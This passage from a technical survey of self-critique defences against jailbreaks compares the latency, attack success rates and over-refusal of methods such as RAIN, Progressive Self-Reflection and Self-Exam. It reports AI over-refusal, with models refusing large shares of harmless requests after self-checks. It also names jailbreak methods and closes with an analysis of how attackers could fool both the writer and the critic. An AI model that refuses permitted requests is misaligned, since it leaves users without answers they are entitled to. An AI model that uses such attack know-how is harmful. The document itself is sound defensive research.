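| Critique, always rewrite | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| One-word verdict, rewrite if flagged | 8.02 | 16.02 | 8.42 |
| One-word verdict, critique and rewrite if flagged | 8.02 | 18.02 | 8.52 |

Rewriting every response, as Gallego did by leaving out the gate, more than doubles the time for every user. With a gate, critiques that find nothing wrong account for 1.9 of the 2.4 extra seconds, so shortening the critique saves more time than avoiding a few rewrites.

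Phute and colleagues used such a verdict, telling the model to reply with one of two short fixed sentences. Llama 2 sometimes strayed from the format, and the researchers had to sort the replies by hand. A bare verdict also gives the model less information to use when it rewrites. In the social bias tests by Wang and colleagues, written critiques helped much more than numerical ones, and the best format was written reasoning followed by a yes or no. The last row of the table is a compromise, in which the model writes a full critique only after a verdict has flagged the answer. It is nearly as fast, but the verdict still comes without reasoning, which may make it less accurate.

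Averages also don't show how long the slowest requests take. Kim and Cho's gate is a classifier that generates no text, so a harmless answer takes little more than the usual 8 seconds. If an answer fails the gate, each round adds 10 seconds, and one that still fails after ten rounds takes 108 seconds. The longest waits are therefore for answers that further rounds often fail to repair.

The 5% is an assumption about ordinary traffic. In a jailbreak test where the critique flags 80% of answers, the same gated loop averages 16.4 seconds. Timings on attack prompts can therefore make a gated defence look much slower than it would be for ordinary users.

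### The wait for the first word

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model writes it. Most people take over a minute to read a 400-token answer, which is about 300 words. The first word appears almost at once and the model writes much faster than people read, so the 8 seconds hardly matter.

A gated answer can't be streamed in this way, because the check must finish before the user sees any of it. In the worked example, the total time rises by only a quarter, to 10 seconds, but the screen stays empty until then. A one-word verdict only shortens the wait to 8.02 seconds.

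If the critique flags the answer, the software can start streaming the new answer at the tenth second, unless that answer must be checked too. Kim and Cho's loop does check it, so the first word appears after 18 seconds at the earliest. Bergeron doesn't recheck its corrected text, which is faster but leaves failed corrections undetected. Bergeron also checks the prompt before the first answer, so even an unflagged request would take 12 seconds with critiques of 100 tokens.

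Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026) write in *Predict, Don't React* that a service that checks finished answers must either hold each answer back until the check is over or show it first and risk displaying something harmful. Removing the text afterwards might spare an ordinary user some distress, but someone seeking a weapon recipe can copy it before it disappears.

### Measured times for Checking as Context

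Wang and colleagues timed all three variants of Checking as Context. The table gives Vicuna's running time as a multiple of its time with no defence, with the ASR for individual GCG attacks in brackets. Without a defence, that ASR was 95%.

| Variant | One round | Two rounds | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaC-self | 3.82 (4%) | 5.68 (2%) | 7.73 (2%) |
| CaC-diverse | 1.08 (6%) | 1.19 (3%) | 1.30 (2%) |
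| CaC-self-instruct | 1.05 (4%) | 1.17 (2%) | 1.31 (1%) |

CaC-self always rewrites, so by the worked example one round should take 2.25 times as long as an undefended answer. The measured multiple is much higher, at 3.82, partly because Vicuna's critiques are not short. In one printed example, the critique is about 65 words and the final refusal about 70. The second and third rounds each add roughly the time of two undefended answers, as expected if a critique is about as long as an answer. The first round adds 2.8, and Wang and colleagues don't explain the difference. Llama 2's multiples were slightly lower, at 3.63, 4.84 and 6.75 for one, two and three rounds.

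At these rates, an 8-second answer would take about 31 seconds with one round and 62 with three, although the third round stopped no further attacks.

CaC-diverse adds little time because it puts stored conversations in front of the prompt and writes only one answer. Wang and colleagues attribute the 8% overhead to the stored text being the same for every user, which lets the software prepare it in advance. With three stored conversations, CaC-diverse matched the ASR of three rounds of CaC-self in about a sixth of the time. However, the model doesn't critique its own answer in this method, so the overhead reflects only the longer prompt.

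The 1.05 figure for CaC-self-instruct is too low for a procedure with three generations. The critique and refusal in the printed example total perhaps 180 tokens. For these to add only 5%, the first answer would have to be about 3,600 tokens long, nine times its length in the worked example.

Wang and colleagues don't explain the figure. This variant can also use stored conversations, and its times are within 0.03 of CaC-diverse's at every number of rounds on both models. The most likely explanation is that they timed a version that read stored critiques and wrote a single answer.

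The ASR of 1% at three rounds is the same as in the paper's main results, which suggests that the timed version also produced those results. If so, the fall in AutoDAN's ASR from 91% to 29% may not have come from a model refining its own answer. Until someone repeats the test, 3.82 is the better estimate of the time a real round takes.

Gallego avoided the extra run time by training the model on its own rewrites, but the defence is then no longer training-free. The other way to save time is to check the answer before the model finishes it.

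### Rewinding a few words at a time

Phute and colleagues mention an earlier defence that made generation take 300% longer. The figure comes from *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), which reports running times of 4.36 times normal for LLaMA 30B, 3.95 for LLaMA 65B and 3.78 for LLaMA-2 70B. The average is about four times normal, or 300% longer.

RAIN (Rewindable Auto-regressive Inference) has the model explore several short continuations of the text so far before committing to one. The software prompts the model to judge whether the response is harmful by choosing between two lettered options, and scores the continuation +1 for "harmless" and −1 for "harmful". It repeats the question with the letters swapped, to offset any bias towards one letter, and averages the two scores. The model then rewinds to where it started and explores again, favouring continuations that have scored well or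 that it has rarely tried. After enough tries, it keeps the continuation it has visited most often and moves on to the next few words.

RAIN's search works much better than repeated sampling. When LLaMA 30B generated 500 complete answers and selected the one it rated best, the share of harmless answers rose from 82.2% to 88.1%. RAIN raised the share to 97.0% and took about four times the normal running time, compared with 500 times for repeated sampling.

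RAIN never changes text after adding it to the response, so the software could show each piece to the user immediately. In the worked example, a fourfold slowdown would reduce the output to 12.5 tokens, or about nine words, a second. That is still roughly twice as fast as most people read, so users might prefer it to looking at a blank screen for ten seconds, although it uses far more computing.

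The timings come from sensitive questions, though, not jailbreaks. Li and colleagues found that the overhead shrinks as the model gets safer, presumably because the search stops early once a continuation scores well. The search might take longer if a jailbreak fills it with harmful continuations.

Against individually optimised GCG attacks, RAIN lowered the ASR from 86% to 72% on Vicuna 7B, from 83% to 38% on Vicuna 13B and from 94% to 19% on Vicuna 33B. The residual failure rates, meaning the fraction of the original ASR that remains, are 0.84, 0.46 and 0.20. RAIN probably worked better on the larger models because they are better critics. Vicuna is a fine-tune of LLaMA, and the LLaMA models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters judged harm correctly on 52%, 60% and 81% of the sensitive questions, so the smallest was barely better than chance. CaC-self did far better on a 7-billion-parameter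 Vicuna with a similar time overhead, although the two tests used different runs of GCG. In a footnote, Li and colleagues limit their claim about RAIN to static attacks.

### How Progressive Self-Reflection works

Phan, Li and Lei (2025), in *Think Twice, Generate Once*, check the answer at regular intervals but go back only when a check fails. Their method, Progressive Self-Reflection (PSR), works like this:

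1. The model writes 32 tokens of its answer.
2. The software inserts a sentence beginning "Let me check if the generated text is harmless or harmful", repeats the text so far and stops just before the verdict.
3. It reads off the probabilities that the model gives to "harmless" and "harmful" as the next word.
4. If "harmless" is at least as probable, the software deletes the inserted text and the model writes another 32 tokens.
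5. If "harmful" is more probable, the software discards everything after the last point that passed a check, and the model continues from there or gives a safe stock reply.

The critic doesn't write anything, so it cannot stray from the format as Llama 2 did for Phute and colleagues. The check also happens early in generation. In the worked example, the model has spent only 0.64 seconds writing a harmful answer when it fails the first check. If the model then gives a 60-token refusal, the whole request takes about 1.9 seconds. The ordinary loop would take 11.2 seconds to reach the same refusal, because it first writes the whole harmful answer and a critique. A harmless 400-token answer would need 12 checks, which add about a quarter of a second if reading takes no time.

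PSR also suits streaming. The software could release each stretch of 32 tokens once it passed its check, so the first word would appear after about two thirds of a second. It would never have to withdraw released text, because a rewind goes back only to the last point that passed. But if harm became apparent only later, the user would already have the earlier part. Phan and colleagues measured only total time.

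The PSR paper is less clear about what happens after a failed check. Its experiments used greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the most probable token, so continuing from the same point would produce the same harmful text unless something in the context changed. The paper also says that PSR can end the generation as soon as it detects harm. If most flagged answers ended in a stock refusal, then r, the share of rewrites that are still unsafe, would be zero by design. The results would then show how well the model detects harm, as in LLM Self Defense, rather than how well it repairs an answer.

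### Where the 77.5% comes from

The abstract reports that PSR cut the ASR of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 77.5% to 5.9%. Phan and colleagues measured this on one benchmark, HEx-PHI, with a harmful opening already written into the model's answer. An attacker can insert such an opening with an open model, or through a paid interface that lets the customer start the reply, but not through an ordinary chat window. Reaching 5.9% also required checks to the end of the answer. With a single check after 32 tokens, the ASR was 11.1%.

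PSR is well suited to attacks with a supplied opening, because the harm is already present at the first check. Without a jailbreak, Llama already refused nearly all AdvBench requests, and the ASR fell from 0.8% to 0.5%. The results for eight established jailbreak methods are more informative. The table gives Llama's ASR by the number of checks allowed.

| Attack | No defence | 1 check | 8 checks | No limit |
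|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 73.9% | 33.8% | 25.0% | 15.8% |
| AutoDAN | 72.9% | 4.0% | 0% | 0% |
| PAIR (a second model keeps rewording the prompt) | 28.6% | 26.5% | 22.5% | 18.4% |
| ReNeLLM (rewording and nested tasks) | 80.5% | 65.8% | 30.5% | 23.9% |
| CodeChameleon (an encrypted coding task) | 96.4% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 60.5% |
| DeepInception (hypnotic, authoritative framing) | 86.6% | 67.6% | 32.7% | 29.1% |
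| In-Context Attack (sample harmful answers) | 49.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Many-shot (hundreds of such samples) | 48.6% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Mean | 67.1% | 36.3% | 22.7% | 18.5% |

With no limit on checks, the mean residual failure rate is about 0.28, compared with 0.08 for the headline result. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better, with its mean attack success rate (ASR) falling from 47.7% to 9.2%. Phan and colleagues write that eight checks bring Llama's ASR below 30% on every attack, but they report 70.7% for CodeChameleon and slightly above 30% for two other attacks.

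AutoDAN defeated CaC-self, but a single check stopped nearly all AutoDAN attacks here. The models are different, so this is only a rough comparison, but it fits the earlier evidence that AutoDAN's harmful answers are easy to recognise and that the defence fails when the jailbreak also influences the rewrite. PSR reduces that risk, particularly if the software substitutes a stock refusal.

The number of checks matters most for attacks that hide the request in a story or a nested task. One check covers only the first 32 tokens, or about 25 words, which may only set the scene. For DeepInception, the ASR was 67.6% after one check and 32.7% after eight, which cover the first 256 tokens. One check was enough against the In-Context Attack, probably because the sample answers lead the model to answer directly.

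Phan and colleagues acknowledge that PSR can catch only what the underlying model recognises as harmful, so more checks don't help much when the model misses the harm entirely. CodeChameleon still succeeded 60.5% of the time against Llama with no limit on checks, much as CodeAttack got past self-examination in Ding and colleagues' tests. Language-game attacks still succeeded 46.2% of the time against Llama, down from 88.6%, and 84.8% against Qwen2.5-7B, down from 95.8%.

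PAIR attacks were also hard to block, and using a larger model didn't help. On Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, PSR cut GCG's success rate from 35.5% to under 1%, but PAIR's only from 25.5% to 21.4%. But the PAIR test was small. Llama's percentages are multiples of 1/49, so the set probably had 49 prompts, and the drop from 28.6% to 18.4% would mean five fewer successful attacks.

The researchers also compared PSR with six separate safety classifiers on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. PSR matched or beat most of them on most attacks without needing memory for a second model. NemoGuard, which has 8 billion parameters, was about as good overall. CodeChameleon was again the exception, with PSR letting 31.5% of those attacks through while PromptGuard and the Prompt Saturation Attack Detector, which read only the prompt, stopped them all. A classifier can flag a prompt full of encrypted code as unusual without decoding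 it, whereas PSR has to recognise harm in the answer.

### What the checks cost, and how the software chooses their number

In theory, each check adds the time needed to generate one token, but the measured increase was much larger. Phan and colleagues timed the method on SamSum, a harmless task of summarising chat messages. Llama took 4,822 seconds to complete the test set with one check per answer, and Qwen2.5-7B took nearly 4,220 seconds with two.

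The paper plots the undefended times but gives no figures for them. An adaptive version of PSR took 4,000 seconds on Llama and 2,752 on Qwen, and the undefended models are very unlikely to have taken longer. One check therefore slowed Llama by at least 20%, and two checks slowed Qwen by at least 53%. Stopping the generation, rereading the text and restarting evidently takes longer than the simple model predicts. The summaries are also usually short, so each check takes up a larger share of the total time than it would in a long answer.

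When the researchers varied the interval between checks from 1 to 256 tokens, 16 gave a better balance of safety and speed than the 32 used in the main experiments. They suspect that longer gaps miss important stretches of text, while checking after every few tokens is very slow.

The adaptive version uses a small neural network to choose the number of checks for each prompt. Before the model starts its answer, the network takes the model's internal representation of the prompt as input and predicts how many checks it will take to expose any harm. Phan and colleagues ran PSR on harmful and harmless prompts and recorded how many checks passed before one flagged harm, using zero for the harmless prompts. They then trained the network to predict these numbers by minimising the squared error.

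PSR with a fixed number of checks is therefore training-free. The faster version also leaves the language model's weights unchanged, but it isn't quite training-free because somebody has to collect labelled prompts, run the simulations and train the network.

In return, the adaptive version was faster and at least as safe as fixed checks. On AdvBench requests with the first ten tokens of a harmful answer supplied, it held Llama's ASR to 8%, compared with 10% for one fixed check, and took 17% less time on SamSum. On Qwen, it matched the safety of two fixed checks, with an ASR below 3%, in 35% less time. The researchers describe the attack as unlike anything in the network's training data. But that data included GCG and AutoDAN prompts, which usually contain AdvBench requests, so the network may have been trained on some of the same requests.

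The network also brings back a weakness that checking the answer was supposed to avoid. Ding and colleagues found that a jailbreak shifts the model's internal representation of a harmful request towards that of a harmless one, and the network takes this representation as input. A new kind of jailbreak could lead it to predict that no checks are needed, and PSR would then never check the answer.

Phan and colleagues report no adaptive attack. Their attack prompts were designed to make the undefended model comply, and nobody adjusted them to get past the checks. With a fixed number of checks, the obvious adjustment is to ask for a long, innocent introduction so that the harmful part starts after the last check. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) reports good results against an adaptive version of GCG. But its method trains the model itself to notice harmful text and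 back up, so those results are little evidence of how well PSR would work.

### Checkers that read along

Much of the recent work on checking unfinished answers uses a separate trained classifier, which can run while the model writes and adds little delay as long as it keeps up. The classifier in *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) labels every token as it appears. *SentGuard* (2026) checks whole sentences instead, because single tokens carry too little meaning for steady judgements. It shows the user only text that has passed. It caught 90.5% of unsafe answers within two sentences, with a false alarm rate of 7.41%.

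Any check on an unfinished answer is made without the rest of the text. According to *FreoStream* (2026), this makes classifiers that check partial answers too strict with harmless answers on sensitive subjects and weaker against jailbreaks. PSR's checks have the same limitation, which may partly explain why a single check does so little against DeepInception.

Kavumba and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by predicting whether an unfinished answer will become harmful. A sentence that begins "To build a bomb, first you must" contains no instructions yet, so a checker that flags only explicit harm would let it pass. They trained their classifier, StreamGuard, on unfinished answers that four language models had each completed four times. An existing safety classifier scored the 16 endings for each answer, and StreamGuard learned to predict the average score from the beginning alone. Of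 813 unsafe answers, the largest version flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. The comparable Qwen3Guard classifier missed 7.9%.

*SafeSpec* (2026) reduces the delay in a different way, by combining safety checks with speculative decoding, a standard technique in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model verifies them together, which is faster than writing them one by one. When the system detects possible harm, it switches to a slower safety mode. With Qwen3-32B as the large model, it switched 0.04 times per prompt on mathematics and science questions, and generation was 2.06 times as fast as with no defence, so the checks took away none of the speed gained from drafting. On jailbreaks, it switched 3.81 times per prompt and generation ran at 0.87 times the speed with no defence, so an attacker waited about 15% longer.

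## Effects on harmless requests

Most people who use a chat model make harmless requests, but a self-critique defence checks the answers to those too. If it wrongly flags an answer as harmful, the user gets a refusal or a weaker answer. Researchers call the refusal of a harmless request over-refusal.

### How a critique can spoil a good answer

Suppose someone asks how to kill (stop) a Python process, and the model answers correctly. Gallego's loop then tells the model to identify the specific ways in which its answer was harmful, without the option of replying that it wasn't. A model trained to follow instructions will probably name a harm, perhaps that stopping the wrong process could destroy someone's work. The loop next tells the model to rewrite the answer without the harmful content. Since the whole answer was about killing a process, the easiest rewrite is a refusal.

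Kim and Cho's critique instruction also presupposes harm, but the model receives it only after the cost model has flagged the answer. Let a be the share of good answers to harmless requests that are sent back for rewriting, and q the share of those that come back as refusals. The loop then turns a × q of the good answers into refusals. Gallego's loop sends every answer back, so a is 1 and the share lost is q. If a loop sends back only flagged answers, and 5% of the good answers are flagged, it can turn at most 5% of them into refusals. Phute and colleagues withhold every flagged answer, so q is 1 and their defence loses every good answer it flags.

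An instruction that let the model reply "nothing is wrong" would probably spoil fewer good answers. But it would also let more attacks through on weakly aligned models, which often failed to find the harm. Kim and Cho chose their wording for this reason.

### Why a low ASR is not enough

A program that replied "I can't help with that" to every message would have an ASR of zero. *Self-Evaluation as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on LLMs* (Brown, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this a trivial defence, because it is perfectly safe but makes the model useless. An evaluation therefore needs a second figure, measured on harmless requests, alongside the ASR.

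That figure often comes from *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), a test set with 250 harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as "What's the best way to gut a fish?" and "How can I build a weapon in Minecraft?" It also has 200 unsafe questions for contrast, most of them made by changing a few words of a harmless one, such as "kill a Python process" to "kill a person". The unsafe questions are meant to expose models that comply with everything, but Röttger and colleagues say they are not a full test of safety.

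The test classifies each answer as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal, which mixes the two. Any direct attempt to answer counts as full compliance, even if it is inaccurate. The test would therefore not penalise a defence for rewriting a good answer into a vague or wrong one.

Mistral-7B-Instruct fully refused 0.8% of the harmless questions, and 9.6% once its prompt included a standard safety instruction. Llama 2 70B's rate fell from 38% to 14% when Röttger and colleagues removed the safety instructions that Meta had originally supplied. A few sentences in the context can greatly change how often a model refuses harmless requests, and a critique instruction adds more sentences of the same kind. The researchers attribute these refusals to oversensitivity to particular words, much like the cost model's reaction to "dangerous" and "unethical" in Kim and Cho's gate.

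Panda, Nizar and Wick (2024), in *LLM Improvement for Jailbreak Defense*, measured how well a defence that improves answers stops jailbreaks and how often it leads to refusals of harmless requests. They tested it on Llama 2 models, with either the model under attack or a separate language model improving the answer. Some versions used only an instruction, and others added worked examples to the prompt. None required training. The researchers also ran existing defences on the same jailbreaks and on standard over-refusal benchmarks, and compared them all by treating each defence as a binary classifier, which sorts items into two groups.

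Seen this way, each request has one of four outcomes:

| | Model refuses | Model answers |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | Correct | Successful attack |
| Harmless request | Over-refusal | Correct |

The ASR uses only the top row. Balanced accuracy, a common measure of classifier performance, averages the share of correct outcomes in each row. A defence that refuses everything scores 100% in the top row and 0% in the bottom one, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than tossing a coin. A defence with an ASR of 10% and an over-refusal rate of 5% scores 90% and 95%, which average to 92.5%.

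Self-improvement cut the ASR of GCG attacks from 46% to 0%, and Panda and colleagues report little increase in over-refusal or loss of ability to follow ordinary instructions. They found over-refusal rates as high as 100% among existing defences. A defence with a 100% rate refuses every harmless prompt in the benchmark, but it might still have the lowest ASR.

This is the most direct evidence that a model can rewrite its answers without refusing many more harmless requests. However, GCG on Llama 2 is easy to defend against. In Wang and colleagues' tests on the 7-billion-parameter version, a simple safety reminder also brought GCG's ASR to zero. Llama 2 was also unusually quick to refuse even without a defence, so a small rise in its refusals is less reassuring than one on a model like Mistral would be.

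*How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also treats defences as classifiers of harmful and harmless requests. It describes a rise in refusals, which it calls a "safety shift", as one of the ways defences work. A defence that only makes the model refuse more often can have the same ASR as one that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests, but the bottom row of the table shows the difference between them.

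### Self-checks on ordinary instructions

Even a neutral question can cause many false alarms. In *The Art of Defending*, Varshney, Dolin and colleagues (2024) had three open models answer 5,300 unsafe prompts and 5,478 harmless ones, then asked each model "Is it harmful?" about its own answers. They counted a yes as a refusal, as in Phute and colleagues' defence. Most of the harmless prompts were simple instructions, such as to explain photosynthesis or describe three methods of time management.

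| Model (7 billion parameters) | Unsafe answers to unsafe prompts | Refusals of harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | 21.0% → 11.2% | 0.4% → 31.5% |
| Vicuna v1.5 | 38.9% → 11.6% | 8.5% → 63.8% |
| Orca-2 | 45.2% → 21.6% | 1.2% → 43.8% |

The check roughly halved Llama 2's unsafe answers, but the model then refused nearly a third of the harmless prompts, which included questions about photosynthesis and time management. That refusal rate is too high for a commercial chatbot. Checking the safety of the prompt instead of the answer cut Llama 2's rate of unsafe answers to 0.3%, but the model then refused 98.3% of the harmless prompts. The 0.3% figure would therefore be misleading without the refusal rate.

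These figures are far worse than the 9% false alarm rate that Phute and colleagues found for Llama 2, but they tested only 50 harmless answers per model and worded the question differently.

Vicuna-7B v1.5 shows a similar spread. When Brown and colleagues used it to check prompts, it flagged 2 of 100 harmless requests. With Varshney and colleagues' prompt check, it refused 36.9% of harmless requests, and its ordinary refusals can explain only 8.5 percentage points of that. The checking instruction and the choice of test prompts seem to matter as much as the model. Engineers should measure the false alarm rate again after changing even a few words of the critique instruction.

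Some checkers also flag harmless requests that contain odd-looking text. Brown and colleagues added the unoptimised string from which GCG starts its search to harmless requests. Vicuna flagged 91% of them and Llama 2 flagged 11%, while Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none. With a string that GCG had optimised, every checker flagged at least 68%. Refusing those requests may be reasonable, since the optimised string is a working attack when someone attaches it to a harmful request. But given Vicuna's result with the unoptimised string, some models might also flag a pasted error log or a garbled document.

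Worked examples can help if they include harmless requests. With two harmful and two harmless examples in the prompt and no self-check, Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to 3.5% of the unsafe prompts and refused 1.5% of the harmless ones. With three examples, all harmful, it gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of the unsafe prompts but refused 40.6% of the harmless ones, which makes it nearly unusable.

Wang and colleagues' CaC-diverse has the same weakness in its design, because it puts three stored conversations about harmful requests before every prompt. They tested it on Llama 2 7B Chat too, but not on harmless requests. Newer models may be less sensitive to such examples. Zhang and colleagues tested In-Context Defense, which also supplies sample refusals. Full refusals of XSTest's harmless questions rose by less than three points on Gemma, Mistral and Phi, and fell slightly on Qwen.

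### Self-Exam on six newer models

Zhang and colleagues compared 11 defences on six small open models from 2024. One was Self-Exam, a method from Phute and colleagues that checks answers but does not rewrite them. GPT-4o-mini classified the answers as refusals or compliance, and the researchers checked 200 of its labels by hand. The table shows each rate without a defence and then with Self-Exam. The ordinary queries come from Open Assistant, a collection of real conversations.

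| Model | XSTest harmless, fully refused | Ordinary queries, fully refused | XSTest unsafe, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.8% → 19.2% | 1.6% → 5.1% | 7.5% → 7.5% |
| Qwen2-7B | 8.0% → 21.6% | 1.6% → 3.2% | 15.0% → 14.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.8% → 10.0% | 2.8% → 5.9% | 31.5% → 25.5% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 6.8% → 13.2% | 1.6% → 3.2% | 18.1% → 16.0% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 0.4% → 4.8% | 2.0% → 3.5% | 28.0% → 25.6% |
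| Gemma-2-9B | 6.4% → 8.0% | 2.8% → 5.1% | 11.1% → 12.0% |

On average, Self-Exam raised full refusals of the harmless XSTest questions by 8.3 percentage points and lowered acceptance of the unsafe ones by 1.8. Llama refused 36 more of the 250 harmless questions but still accepted 15 unsafe ones. Only Phi had a sizeable safety gain. Gemma accepted slightly more unsafe questions. Self-Exam cannot have caused that increase because it only withholds answers, so differences of about a point are probably noise from sampling or labelling.

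Llama Guard, a separate classifier, was about as effective as Self-Exam against unsafe questions and led to fewer refusals of harmless ones. Qwen accepted 14% of unsafe questions with either defence, but it fully refused 8.4% of harmless questions with Llama Guard and 21.6% with Self-Exam. On Mistral, the two defences again had nearly equal effects on unsafe questions, and full refusals of harmless ones were 0.8% with Llama Guard and 4.8% with Self-Exam. Llama Guard did require training, but others had already done it.

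Self-Defend, which has the model examine the request before answering, impaired responses to harmless requests far more than Self-Exam did. It reduced Mistral's acceptance of unsafe questions from 28% to 1%, the best result on that model, but Mistral then fully refused 80.8% of the harmless XSTest questions and 67.7% of the ordinary queries. Mistral's score on school mathematics also fell from 55% to 1%.

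The safety column is weak evidence about jailbreaks, because XSTest's unsafe questions are plain one-sentence requests. The models refused most of them without the check, and the answers they did give were probably among the least alarming, so a critic could easily pass them. Self-Exam can do much better against jailbreaks, as it did against AutoDAN in Ding and colleagues' test. The over-refusal columns are more useful, since harmless users don't send jailbreaks and the check would handle their requests much as it did here.

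Zhang and colleagues are inconsistent about how serious Self-Exam's over-refusal is. In their summary table, they rate the link between Self-Exam's family of defences and over-refusal as negligible, but in the text they list Self-Exam among the methods that often refuse harmless prompts. The family contains only Self-Exam and Llama Guard, so the mild rating may reflect Llama Guard's results. Self-Exam's own XSTest results support the description in the text.

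The paper also swaps the sizes of the XSTest sets, giving 250 unsafe and 200 harmless questions. The percentages show that this is only a slip in the writing. Nearly all the refusal rates for harmless questions are multiples of 0.4%, which fits 250 questions, and most of the acceptance rates for unsafe ones are multiples of 0.5%, which fits 200. The paper reports 1,000 ordinary queries, but their refusal rates also move in steps of about 0.4%, which suggests about 250. If so, the rise from 1.6% to 3.2% on Qwen is four extra refusals.

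### Accuracy and token costs

Self-Exam hardly affected test scores. On three models, accuracy in mathematics, health and law fell by at most 1.7 percentage points, and usually by less than one. The largest drop on any test was 3.5 points, for Llama on following detailed instructions. Exam questions seldom contain alarming words, so the critic was unlikely to flag the answers, and unflagged answers reach the user unchanged. Qwen's scores changed by less than a point while its refusals of harmless XSTest questions nearly tripled, so stable test scores are poor evidence that a defence avoids over-refusal.

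Phan and colleagues rely on similar evidence for Progressive Self-Reflection, which checks the answer every 32 tokens. With unlimited checks, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 80.7% on school mathematics, compared with 79.8% without the defence, and its general knowledge score rose from 60.8% to 61.2%. They acknowledge that the check could flag harmless text as harmful and make the model backtrack unnecessarily.

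They also found that some prompts in a benchmark of malicious instructions are harmless or at least debatable. One is a question about how to use tax shelters to reduce taxable income. The answer recommends retirement accounts, and GPT-4o answered the question too. If a defence refused such a prompt, the benchmark would count the refusal as a safety improvement, even though the user lost a useful answer. Over-refusal can therefore account for part of a fall in ASR.

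On ordinary queries, Self-Exam increased output tokens by 2% to 12%, and total time by about the same, because the verdict is short. Input tokens grew by a factor of 9 to 16, mostly because the check needs its own instructions and a copy of the answer. SmoothLLM took about six times as long as using no defence.

None of the 11 defences critiques an answer and then rewrites it, so the benchmark has no direct figure for the full loop. A rewriting loop that uses Self-Exam's critic as a gate should refuse fewer harmless requests than Self-Exam, since some flagged answers would be changed but still useful. Without a gate, the loop might also be less accurate, because it would rewrite every correct answer, and Huang and colleagues found that self-correction lowered GPT-4's mathematics score.

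The same trade-off appears in defences for reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer. *ReasoningGuard* (2025) reports that some defences that perform well against attacks reject too many of XSTest's harmless questions, and claims that its own method strikes a better balance.

### Fifty harmless users for each harmful request

Test sets contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, but harmful requests are presumably rare on a public service. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful and the critic wrongly flags 5% of harmless answers, the defence affects about 50 harmless requests for each harmful one. Even if the critic catches every harmful answer, only about 2% of its flags (1 in 51) are correct.

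The ratio is higher if one counts only the attacks that the defence stops, because some harmful requests would have failed anyway and others get through the loop. If 80% of harmful requests succeed without a defence and the loop stops 85% of those, it prevents 0.68 unsafe answers per harmful request. About 73 harmless users are then affected for each unsafe answer prevented.

With the same share of harmful requests, the measured rates give very different results:

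| Rise in refusals of harmless requests | Extra harmless users refused per harmful request |
|---|---|
| 0.1 points | 1 |
| 2.3 points (Self-Exam on ordinary queries, average of six models) | 23 |
| 5 points | 50 |
| 31.1 points (Llama 2 checking its own answers, Varshney and colleagues) | 311 |

If about one request in 1,000 is harmful, a defence needs a false alarm rate of about 0.1% to refuse no more harmless requests than there are harmful ones. Small tests can't show that a rate is this low. If a checker raises no false alarms in n independent trials, its true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/n. GPT-4 raised none on Brown and colleagues' 100 plain harmless requests, which is compatible with a rate of 3%, or 30 harmless requests refused for every harmful one received. GPT-3.5 raised none on 50 harmless answers in Phute and colleagues' test, which is compatible with a rate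 of 6%. Showing a rate below 0.1% would take about 3,000 harmless prompts with no false alarms, and the prompts would have to resemble the service's real traffic.

Refusing fifty harmless requests may be justified to withhold a workable weapon recipe, but not to prevent a rude joke. A gate could use a stricter threshold for the most dangerous subjects and a looser one elsewhere, although the critic would then have to give more than a yes or no.

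People who ask about sensitive subjects probably get more than their share of false refusals. In five of Zhang and colleagues' six models, all but Gemma, Self-Exam raised refusals more on XSTest's alarming-sounding questions than on ordinary queries. The researchers point out that sensitive questions include legitimate medical, legal and mental-health ones, and that a refusal can do the most harm to people who have nowhere else to ask.

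## Attacks aimed at the critic as well as the writer

GCG, AutoDAN and most other published jailbreaks are built to fool the model that writes the answer (the writer), not a critic, because the systems they were designed to attack usually didn't have one. An attacker who knows about the critic can search for a prompt that gets past both the writer and the critic, and results against static attacks are a poor guide to how often that search succeeds.

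The critic is vulnerable because it reads text that the attacker influences. A critic that reads the prompt sees the attacker's own words, and even one that reads only the answer may see text shaped by the attacker's instructions.

### How a misled critic undoes the defence

The final ASR is s × [m + (1 − m) × r], where s is the undefended ASR, m is the share of unsafe answers that the critic misses, and r is the share of rewrites that fail. Misleading the critic raises m. In the table, only m changes, while s stays at 0.80 and r at 0.10.

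| Share missed by the critic (m) | Final ASR |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 0.25 | 0.26 |
| 0.50 | 0.44 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 |
| 1.00 | 0.80 |

When m is 0.90, the loop stops fewer than one in ten of the attacks that would have succeeded.

An attack on both models usually fools the writer less often, because the same text must also fool the critic. The final ASR can still rise. If s fell to 0.50 while m rose from 0.05 to 0.90, the final ASR would be 0.46, about four times what it was before.

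Attackers can also keep trying, and one who sees a refusal learns something from it and can adjust the next prompt.

### Mistakes that writer and critic share

The writer and critic may also fail on the same prompts without any effort by the attacker. Let u be the share of all attack prompts on which the critic would miss the harm, and ρ the correlation between the two kinds of failure, where 0 means that they are unrelated. The share of prompts on which both fail is

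s × u + ρ × √[s(1 − s) × u(1 − u)]

If the writer produces a harmful answer on 50% of prompts (s = 0.50) and the critic misses 10% of harm on average (u = 0.10), both fail on 5% of prompts when their failures are independent. A correlation of 0.3 between the failures raises that to 9.5%, which means the critic misses 19% of the harmful answers the writer produces.

Ding and colleagues' figures for models judging jailbreak prompts imply that a model's failures as writer and as critic have a correlation of about 0.22 for Llama-3.1-8B and close to zero for Qwen2.5-7B. Using the same weights for both jobs therefore doesn't guarantee shared mistakes on static attacks. But an adaptive attacker searches for prompts on which both writer and critic fail, and needs to find only a few.

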